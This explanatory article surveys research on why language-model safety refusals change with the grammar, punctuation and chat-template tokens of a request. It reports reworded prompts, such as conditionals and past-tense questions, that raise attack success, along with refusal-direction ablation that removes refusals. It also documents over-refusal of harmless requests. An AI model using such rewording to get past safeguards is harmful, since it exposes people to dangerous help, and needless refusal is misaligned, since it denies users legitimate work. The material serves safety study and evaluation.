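# Why safety refusals depend on the form of a request, and how to tie them to its meaning

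## What is a safety refusal, and what would make it invariant?

A safety refusal is a reply in which an AI language model declines a request because the request is harmful or because the model treats it as harmful. Companies that build chat models train them to refuse requests for help with violence or fraud, for example, and to answer ordinary requests. Researchers have found that whether a model refuses often depends on the form of a request as well as its meaning. Changing the grammar or punctuation can turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse, even though the user still wants the same thing. The surface form of a request is everything about it that can change without changing its meaning. A refusal is invariant if its probability stays the same when only the surface form changes.

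Some failures to help are not safety refusals, such as when a model cannot open a file. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance based on what they deliver, so a reply that opens with an apology and then supplies the whole answer counts as compliance. It sorts non-compliance further by the reason the model gives, which may be a lack of ability, the provider's rules, the wrongness of the request, or nothing at all. When Li and colleagues tested 16 recent models on 200 harmful prompts, the models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%.

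### From a message to a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. Each token also has its own vector of numbers, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens before it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes the prompt as t₁, …, t_T and this probability as p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

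In a chat product, software places the user's text in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template is a fixed arrangement of marker tokens that show where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual three roles: "system" for background instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. After the user's text, one marker closes the user's turn and another opens the assistant's, which is the model's cue to reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such markers as structural delimiters with no linguistic content. But they occupy positions between the request and the first word of the reply, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for the mechanism of refusal at those positions.

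At every token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and each layer of the model adds to it twice:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token and appends it to the text. It repeats this process until it produces a marker that ends the reply. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token. Under sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so it can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

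Nothing in this machinery is a separate switch for refusing. A refusal is a string of tokens like any other reply, and it has a probability like any other. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, define the refusal probability of a prompt as the total probability that the model gives to a fixed list of refusal replies. If R is the set of replies y that count as refusals, then

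P(refuse | x) = Σ p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …, summed over all y in R.

### How training teaches refusal

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but a model with only this training is a poor assistant. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and to refuse. Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives only his name and terms of office.

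Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Trainers collect prompts x with the replies y that the model should give, and adjust the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model finds the desired reply likely. The sum runs over the tokens of the reply only, so the model learns to produce replies and not to predict prompts. To teach refusal, trainers mix harmful prompts with polite refusals into the ordinary examples. Lu and colleagues used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Their two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, then withstood more than 90% of harmful prompts. They also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful.

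The training loss contains no term for *why* a refusal is right. A model can lower the loss by using any property of the prompts that helps predict an opening such as "I'm sorry", whether that is the harm itself or the way people happened to phrase the harmful examples.

In preference training, people or another AI model compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Trainers then fit a reward model that gives each reply a score r. The probability of preferring the chosen reply to the rejected one is modeled as σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A refusal can be the better reply to a harmful prompt or the worse reply to a harmless one. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

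In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward model or some other check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) scored each reply to a safety-related prompt by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously harmful reply has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however useful it is. A refusal is safe, but it gets a high reward only if it also helps, for instance by explaining itself and offering an alternative. They used this method in GPT-5 because plain refusal training had proved brittle. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one prompt asking for technical details about pyrotechnics but flatly refused another that asked for the same details in different words. Scoring the reply puts less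 emphasis on the prompt's wording, but the model must still produce the reply from the prompt's tokens, so its replies can still depend on wording.

### Invariance and responsiveness

Write t(x) for any rewording of a request x that keeps its meaning. Refusal is invariant if, for every x and every such t,

P(refuse | t(x)) = P(refuse | x).

This is a special case of counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z been z and everything else stayed the same. For refusals, Z is the surface form of the request.

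Other papers define the same idea for one kind of request at a time. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, 2026) define safety robustness as the stability of safe behaviour when a harmful intent is fixed and only the surface form varies. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, 2025) study harmless requests. They count a contradiction whenever a model accepts one prompt but rejects another with a similar meaning, as measured by an automatic similarity score. Their test records only whether the model refuses, which is easier to observe than the probability of refusal but coarser. For example, if a rewording lowers the chance of refusing a harmful request from 95% to 60%, the model still probably refuses, but it fails to refuse eight times as often.

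Invariance alone is cheap. A model that refuses everything has P(refuse | x) = 1 for every x, so the equation holds under any rewording whatever, and the model is useless. A model that answers everything satisfies it too. A definition worth having therefore needs a companion requirement, responsiveness: refusal must change when the meaning changes from harmless to harmful. For a harmless request a and a harmful request b, however few words separate them,

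P(refuse | a) should be near 0, and P(refuse | b) near 1.

The model that always refuses gives 1 and 1, and fails.

Counterfactual pairs test responsiveness directly. Each pair consists of two requests with almost the same wording but different meanings that call for different responses. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, "kill a Python process", a routine computing task, becomes "kill a person". *Safety for Whom?* (2026) keeps a named event or institution fixed within each pair and changes the task from explaining it factually to advocating or persuading, so a model cannot pass by reacting only to the topic.

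The two requirements can conflict in training. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found image-recognition networks that were both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then showed that reducing the first fault can worsen the second. One classifier of handwritten digits was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of pixels up to a set size. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The classifier agreed with human judges 60% of the time on images that an automated method had altered to look like a different digit, and 12% of the time on images altered by hand.

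As with images, a model that learns to ignore some changes to a request must still respond to every change that matters, and someone has to decide which changes those are. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always places inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Deciding which changes matter is even harder for refusals because form sometimes carries meaning. For example, the past tense can turn a request for instructions into a question about history.

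### A worked example

Each prompt in the XSTest pair can be written as a command or as a question. A model that refuses based on meaning would refuse the harmful prompt in both forms, while a model that refuses based on form would refuse both commands, including the harmless one.

| | Command | Question |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | "Tell me how to kill a person." By meaning: refuse. By form: refuse. | "How do I kill a person?" By meaning: refuse. By form: answer. |
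| **Harmless** | "Tell me how to kill a Python process." By meaning: answer. By form: refuse. | "How do I kill a Python process?" By meaning: answer. By form: answer. |

The model that goes by form answers the harmful question and refuses the harmless command. Yet both models would score perfectly on a test that contained only harmful commands and harmless questions. It is easy to build such a test by accident from existing test sets, because Röttger and colleagues wrote all their prompts as questions, while the requests in JBB-Behaviors, a common source of harmful prompts, are all commands.

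Whether a request is phrased as a command is a spurious feature here, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Veitch and colleagues trace such correlations to an unobserved common cause or to the way people select the data. If the people gathering harmful examples collect mostly commands, the correlation appears without anyone intending it.

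Real models are unlikely to follow a rule as crude as "refuse commands", since people phrase most harmless requests as commands too. Two other rules are more plausible. A model might refuse anything that contains the word "kill". It would then refuse in all four cells, so its refusals would be invariant to grammar, but it would wrongly refuse the harmless requests about Python. Röttger and colleagues blame this kind of oversensitivity to particular words for the needless refusals they saw. Or a model might refuse only if a request is harmful *and* a command. This rule gives the right result in three cells, but the model would answer the harmful question. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes from experiments on changes of grammar that refusal depends partly on such a combination.

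### Measuring the two errors

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer under a stated test. The rate depends heavily on the test. Klerings and colleagues count a success if at least one of ten tries yields a harmful answer. If each try had an independent 10% chance of success, their rate would be 65%, compared with 10% for a single try.

A model's over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in XSTest under its original system instructions, including a question about where to buy a can of coke. Lu and colleagues found that strengthening safety training increased refusals of both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the over-refusal rate.

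KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, as Σ P log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero only when the two are identical. If a model refuses one wording 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, the divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The divergence of the second from the first is about 0.51, because KL divergence is not symmetric.

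The remaining tools examine the model's internals. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether certain information can be read from the model's internal values. Klerings and colleagues, for instance, average these values separately over harmful and harmless prompts, then classify a new prompt by which average its values are closer to. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

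A refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream along which activations predict and influence refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed candidates by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, and kept the candidate that controlled refusal best. In 13 open chat models, removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, citing possible dangers.

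## How much do refusals change when only the grammar changes?

In August 2026 Klerings and colleagues put the same requests to 16 chat models in eight grammatical forms. Every model gave harmful answers to more of the requests in at least one other form than when they were phrased as commands. The increase from the command to each model's worst form ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points.

### Eight ways to ask

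The requests were the 200 commands in JBB-Behaviors, 100 of them harmful and 100 harmless ones on related subjects that merely look harmful. Klerings and colleagues added seven other forms of each:

- a statement
- a conditional, which puts the matter as a hypothetical case
- a nominalized form, which turns the verb into a noun ("the baking of bread" for "bake bread")
- a question in the present tense
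- a question in the past tense
- a question in the future tense
- a question in the passive voice

An earlier study found that past-tense questions often get past refusals, but turning a command into a past-tense question changes both the mood and the tense. A present-tense question changes only the mood, so it separates the two effects. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gave harmful answers to 0 in 100 harmful requests written as commands, 11 in 100 written as present-tense questions, and 17 in 100 written as past-tense questions. Most of the increase came from asking instead of commanding, and the rest came from the past tense.

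Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the rewordings. It sometimes refused to rephrase a harmful request, so the researchers gave it five tries and wrote the rest by hand. They also checked samples of every form for correct grammar. A sentence can pass that check even if its meaning has changed slightly, which matters especially for the conditional.

The models were two sizes from each of eight families: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Olmo 3, Apertus, DeepSeek and Tulu 3. They have 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All are open-weight, which means that anyone can download those numbers.

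Each model wrote ten replies to each prompt, sampled at random and cut off at 300 tokens. A prompt counted as a success if WildGuard, a model built to classify such replies, labelled at least one of the ten both compliant and harmful. The researchers labelled 120 replies themselves and agreed with WildGuard on 110 (91.7%). In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled as a refusal a reply that the researchers had labelled as an answer, so it probably undercounts harmful answers.

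The tenth disagreement went the other way, and errors of that kind add up over ten replies. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of refusals as harmful answers, a model that refused everything would still appear to fail on about 10% of requests. But these errors would also inflate the failure rate for commands, so most of their effect should cancel when one form is compared with another.

### The worst form and the size of the model

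The conditional was the worst form for all 16 models. Tulu 3 70B had the smallest rise over the command form, at 15 points, and Apertus 8B had the largest, at 71. Tulu's smaller rise may be partly due to its background instructions, which described it as a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Most of the other models had no background instructions, and the few that did were instructed only to be helpful.

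Larger models did not reliably do better. In three of the eight families (Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek), the larger model had the larger rise. Klerings and colleagues suggest that these models become more prone to memorizing surface patterns as they grow, but the comparison of sizes can't confirm this. Part of the explanation could be arithmetic, because the rise is a difference between two rates. Suppose a small model fails on 30% of commands and 75% of conditionals, a rise of 45 points, while a larger one fails on 5% and 60%, a rise of 55 points. The larger model has the larger rise even though it is safer in both forms.

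Size alone also doesn't change the training data, so if most of the refused requests in a model family's data are commands, its larger models learn from the same imbalance.

Larger models do seem to handle some other changes of wording better. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested single-word substitutions on Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On harmful prompts, the larger models were less sensitive to the substitutions, though still affected by them. The tests changed vocabulary, not grammar, so they don't contradict the grammar result, but they are evidence against a general rule that larger models depend more on the form of a request.

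### What ten tries and the worst form do to the figure

The measure behind the 71-point rise counts any success in ten tries and reports only the worst form. Both choices raise the number, so it does not mean that a user who rephrases a request once is 71 points more likely to get a harmful answer.

Take an invented model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of commands on a single try, to 10% of conditionals, and to 5% of requests in each of the other six forms. If every request in a form carries the same risk p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is

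1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

This comes to 10% for commands, 65% for conditionals and 40% for each of the others. The rise over the command form then depends on how one reports it:

| Rise over the command form | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of the seven other forms** | 5 points | 34 points |
| **Worst form** | 9 points | 56 points |

The model's behaviour is identical in all four cells.

Real requests are not all equally likely to be answered, and that can weaken the effect of retrying. If a model always answered the same 10 conditionals out of 100 and never the others, its answer rate would be 10% after one try or ten. For Gemma 2 2B, the answer rate rose by 60 points in the worst form with ten sampled replies, and by 24 points with a single greedy reply. Averaged over all seven forms, the greedy rise was about 14 points.

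The larger figure is fair for an attacker, who can retry and look for the form least likely to be refused. The average on one try better fits someone who simply words a request differently. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, analysed 2,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. Direct commands made up 34.1% of the prompts that asked for something in 2023 and 28.0% in 2025, and questions seeking information were about as common. Safety tests written entirely as commands therefore leave out most of the ways people ask.

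Picking the worst form also tends to overstate the failure rate, because the highest estimate may be high partly by chance. If a model's true failure rate is 20% in every form, each estimate from 100 requests has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest of seven independent estimates will be about 5 points too high on average. The researcher would then report a rise that doesn't exist. In practice the forms share the same 100 requests, so their errors are correlated and the false rise is smaller.

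Klerings and colleagues handle this with a paired bootstrap. Write S_f for the share of harmful requests that draw at least one harmful answer in form f. The reported rise is

Δ = max S_f − S_command, with the maximum taken over the other seven forms.

To see how far Δ could vary by chance, they draw 100 requests at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and keep each request's results in all eight forms together. They then find the worst form in this new set and compute Δ again. They repeat this 10,000 times and use the spread of the results to get a 95% confidence interval. Keeping each request's results together means that a request that is easy to get answered in every form affects both sides of the subtraction. Because they choose the worst form again in each draw, the interval also reflects uncertainty about which form is worst, which it would not if they had fixed the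 form in advance.

The bootstrap does not fully remove the upward bias, because each draw also takes a maximum. That bias hardly matters here. The conditional came out worst for all 16 models, so someone could have picked it using one model and tested it on the other 15. Every model's increase held up under the bootstrap, and even the smallest, 15 points, is about three times the chance effect in the example above.

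### The same forms and harmless requests

A model that refuses fewer conditionals might also make fewer needless refusals. The results for Gemma 2 2B allow a direct comparison, with one reply per request and 100 requests of each kind:

| Form | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Question, present | 11 | 16 |
| Question, future | 12 | 16 |
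| Question, past | 17 | 17 |
| Question, passive | 10 | 8 |
| Nominalized | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

The model refused both harmful and harmless requests most often when they were commands or statements. Rephrasing statements as conditionals led to 22 fewer refusals of harmful requests and 22 fewer refusals of harmless ones. This change therefore made the model less likely to refuse, but no better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

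The model refused every harmful command, but if needless refusals and harmful answers count equally, it made 25 mistakes on the 200 commands and 32 on the 200 conditionals. That difference is much smaller than the difference in harmful answers alone. Few people would weigh the two errors equally, though, since a harmful answer can do far more damage than a needless refusal.

Some changes of form reduce one kind of error without much increasing the other. The model did about as well on harmful requests phrased as passive questions as on those phrased as present-tense questions, and the passive form led to half as many needless refusals. With 100 requests per cell, differences of a few points could be due to chance, and the results come from one small model.

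Phrasing a request as a command seems to cause a refusal only when something in the content already makes one likely. As a control, Klerings and colleagues gave three larger models 60 plainly harmless everyday requests, all phrased as commands, ten times each. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B refused none of them, and Apertus 8B refused 1%. On the harmless commands from JBB-Behaviors, which resemble harmful ones, Qwen refused 35%, Gemma 10% and Apertus 20%.

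### Closed and newer models

All 16 models are far less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. The evidence on closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers' services, comes from tests that change more than the grammar of a request.

Zhou and colleagues gave 370 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. They used the original form of each request and four rewordings: a paraphrase made by machine translation into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They took one reply from each model to each version, with random sampling turned off. The most dangerous rewording was not the same for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original form showed a reliable difference, and in most of those six the rewording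 made the model safer.

The indirect question, the form in this test closest to the conditional, did not have the same effect. It cut harmful answers from 18.9% to 6.8% in DeepSeek-V3 and from 14.9% to 7.3% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely changed the rate in the two GPT models. Some of the disagreement with Klerings and colleagues must come from the different models and the single try, and some may come from changes in meaning. An automatic judge found that the indirect questions kept the original intent in only 82.4% of cases, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings, because some had softened into abstract questions.

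The results also depend on what counts as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the indirect questions less often than the originals (61.6% against 71.4%), even though it gave half as many harmful answers. Many of its replies neither refused nor gave usable help. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as a failure only if it was of practical use for the harm. Under a looser standard, the same replies could count as evidence that indirect questions are dangerous.

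The averages moved little, but rewording did change how the models responded to some individual requests. For 5% to 13% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, the original drew a safe reply and at least one rewording drew an unsafe one. The models answered 6% to 18% of the harmless XSTest prompts in their original form but refused them in at least one other form. Chance variation between replies does not explain the harmful cases. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the original requests five times on two of the models, the wording of the replies often changed, but no safe reply became unsafe.

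Different requests failed in different forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to at most 14.9% of requests in any single form, but to 27.8% in at least one of the five. Klerings and colleagues' worst-form measure doesn't capture this difference because it uses the same worst form for all requests. An attacker who tried every form on every request would succeed at least as often as their figures show, and probably more often.

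Gondil (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, using 300 requests that ranged from safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved consistently across the versions for 87% to 89% of the requests, and GPT-5.2 for 75%. These averages probably overstate the models' consistency on requests they might refuse. Two thirds of the requests were safe, edgy or borderline, and even the borderline ones were refused only 0.3% of the time, which left little room for inconsistency. On the other hand, the paraphrases changed wording in general, not just grammar, and some of the inconsistency could be ordinary randomness between replies.

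Bigger changes of style have bigger effects. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) varied the emotional tone of harmful requests. The effect was largest on open-weight models, but attack success also rose by about 20 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 19 on Grok 4. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models from many developers, which gave harmful answers to about 4% of plain requests and 55% of heavily restyled ones. Such heavy rewriting also gives the model a different task, so little of the gap can be attributed to grammar.

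Recent closed models therefore probably still respond to wording, but none of these tests shows how much they respond to grammar alone. Repeating the eight-form experiment on them would also be harder than on open-weight models, because the product may refuse before the model does. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) traces about half of the refusals by Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described in July 2026, to a separate classifier that screens the input. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in its own chat product further improve the handling of harmful requests, and that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That average could stay low even if harmless requests in one grammatical form were refused much more often than the rest. A fair test would need harmful and harmless requests in every form, and a record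 of whether each refusal came from the classifier or the model.

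## Why would punctuation and template tokens affect a refusal?

Turning a command into a question usually changes its punctuation as well as its grammar. For example, the JBB-Behaviors commands that Klerings and colleagues print have no closing full stop, while a question normally ends in a question mark. This small difference could matter because a language model's vector at the position of a punctuation mark or chat template marker can hold information about everything before it, even though the token itself has almost no meaning. Experiments show that several models rely on the template markers after a user's message when they refuse. Other experiments show that models use punctuation to keep track of sentiment, but nobody has yet shown the same for refusal.

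### How a full stop can hold a sentence

The attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, runs in parallel units called heads. A head turns the vector at each position i into a value vᵢ, gives that position a weight aᵢ, and adds up the weighted values:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_T v_T,

where T is the position being updated and the weights add up to 1.

In "Tell me how to kill a Python process.", the vector at "kill" contains nothing about Python, because that word comes later. The vector at the full stop can combine information from both words, and the full stop also marks the end of the sentence. Later positions can then get the combined meaning from the full stop instead of working it out again from the words. But they can also draw on every word directly, so it takes experiments to find out whether models store such summaries and whether they use them.

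In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models store a sentence's content in the vector at its full stop. They trained a separate, smaller network to rebuild sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." from that vector alone. The 80 occupations and 16 verbs they used allowed about 100,000 possible sentences. The network rebuilt them perfectly from every model, at all five layers tested. Counting only exact matches, it was usually right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of the time for sentences with complex grammar.

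The full stop's vector holds most of the information in the sentence, including who helped whom. But McCoy and colleagues point out that a newly trained network extracted this information, so the test can't show that the language model uses it.

Punctuation also seems to store more than most words do. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained copies of several models to rebuild the preceding text from a single token's vectors. They scored each token by

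Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ),

where w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ is the preceding text and eᵢ combines the token's vectors from all layers. A low score means that the preceding text is easy to recover. Punctuation marks and determiners, such as "the", had the lowest scores, while nouns were among the tokens with the highest.

### What happens when the punctuation is gone

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted all punctuation from the questions in two benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Accuracy fell for all four models on both:

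| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 33.3% |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by an average of 1.1 points on MMLU and 3.9 on BABILong. Deleting only the articles ("a", "an" and "the") lowered MMLU scores by about the same amount, but BABILong scores by only 1.4 points, so punctuation seems to matter more in long texts.

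This doesn't prove that the models had been storing summaries in punctuation marks, because deleting a full stop also removes the boundary between two sentences and leaves text unlike most of what the model saw in training. Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking GPT-4o to delete only the punctuation and common function words that the meaning didn't require. Accuracy still fell, by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong. Since this version deleted words too, it can't isolate the effect of punctuation.

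### Changing the vectors and leaving the text alone

A cleaner test keeps the text intact and changes only the model's internal values. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy the values at chosen positions from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. If the output changes, the model was using information at those positions.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. At the end of each story, the two are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict how one of them feels. Tigges and colleagues measured the gap between the scores that Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, gave to "excited" and "nervous". They then replaced values from "John hates parties," with values from "John loves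 parties," and likewise for the other person. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model drew on each position as before.

Replacing the values for whole phrases, commas included, reduced the gap by 75%. Replacing only the words reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas by 37%. The commas, which express no feeling, therefore mattered about as much as the words.

Punctuation mattered more when the information had to travel further. In a version with full stops, replacing the values at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the phrases before them. Inserting 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase raised the ratio to 1.15. If refusal worked the same way, a full stop would matter more in a long message than in a one-line request.

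Tigges and colleagues also found the effect in real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia had classified correctly as positive or negative. Removing the sentiment direction from the vectors at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half the drop. Removing random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than one point.

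*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used similar patching to study how Llama 2 13B labels statements as true or false. The values that influenced the label were at the statement's last token and at the punctuation after it, so a model can also store a summary outside punctuation.

### Not every model depends on punctuation

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. Then they set tokens' vectors to zero, one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the full stops and question marks, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed every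 other token.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. In three of Gemma's layers, it was sufficient but not necessary.

Even the GPT-2 result may overstate the role of punctuation. Most of it comes from the question mark, which was sufficient in layer 4 and the last five layers. In the example above, the question mark is also the last token, and a language model produces its answer from the last position. If the other prompts end the same way, information would have to reach the question mark whether or not punctuation has any special role. The full stops don't have this problem, but in GPT-2's first five layers they were necessary and not sufficient.

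Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a different prompt, then asked a question based on that other prompt. DeepSeek's answers matched the other prompt about 20% of the time when the swap was made in the early layers, about 60% at layer 4, and about 20% again after that. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was hardly any effect in Gemma. They suggest that Gemma may differ because it can process longer texts or because it learned from a larger model, but they didn't test either explanation.

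For refusal, the question mark's position matters more than the fact that it is punctuation. In a chat product, the template markers come after the user's closing punctuation, so it is never the last token.

### Why researchers look for refusal at the template markers

Template markers are a convenient place to compare requests because they are the same whatever the user wrote. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains this advantage using sentences that end in a full stop. Any difference between two sentences' vectors at the full stop must have come from earlier in the text, whereas vectors at different final words also reflect the words themselves. The markers after a message are also useful because they follow the whole request and come immediately before the reply.

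To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues therefore compared 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every marker after the message and at every layer. Five such markers and 32 layers, for example, would give 160 candidate directions. The researchers chose among these by testing them on another 32 instructions of each kind.

That choice shows where researchers can find the direction, but not where in the text it has its effect. To remove a direction r̂ of length 1, Arditi and colleagues changed each vector x to

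x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

at every layer and every position, including the user's own words. When they added the direction to cause refusals, they did so at one layer but again at every position. These experiments can't prove that the template markers are where the direction influences refusal, because none of them changed the markers alone.

The best marker also varies between models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used the second-to-last marker for Gemma 2 9B and the last one for Qwen 7B. For Llama 3 8B, it used the second-to-last marker to add a direction and the marker that closes the user's turn to remove one. The paper also found more than one direction. Its 11 sets of prompts covered harmful requests, unclear requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between the directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6,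 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

Klerings and colleagues also relied on a template marker. To study what causes grammatical sensitivity, they measured refusal in Gemma 2 2B with the direction that Arditi's team had found at the last position, where the effects of a request's wording, grammar and punctuation have already mixed together.

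### Changing only the template region

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the markers separately from the message in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. They hypothesized that models base refusals too heavily on information gathered in the template region, their name for the tokens between the end of the message and the start of the reply. They tested this on six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, the project that produced JBB-Behaviors, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens so they could swap values position by position.

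They first measured how much attention the last position gives to each region. For a head, let α be the total weight on a region, averaged over requests. The shift is

δ = α(harmful) − α(harmless).

In all the models, more attention heads had a large positive shift in weight for the template region than a large negative one, and the message showed the opposite pattern. These patterns partly reflect the same change, because a head's weights add up to 1. In one head of Llama 3 8B, for instance, the weight moved from the word "tea" in a harmless request to the marker "assistant" in a harmful one. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence, because the value it multiplies may have little effect.

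Leong and colleagues therefore used patching. To measure quickly whether the model was about to comply, they computed a direction from the average final-layer vectors for harmful and harmless requests. A request's score is how far its vector lies along that direction, and a higher score means the model is more likely to comply. The score separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy on average.

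While a model processed a harmful request, the researchers patched one region, replacing its attention values with those from the matching harmless request, and left the other region unchanged. They measured the effect as the change in the harmful request's score divided by the gap between the two requests' scores. For example, if the harmful request scores −5 and the harmless one +5, a patch that raises the harmful request's score to +2 has an effect of 7/10, or 0.7. They never patched the last position, because the score comes directly from it.

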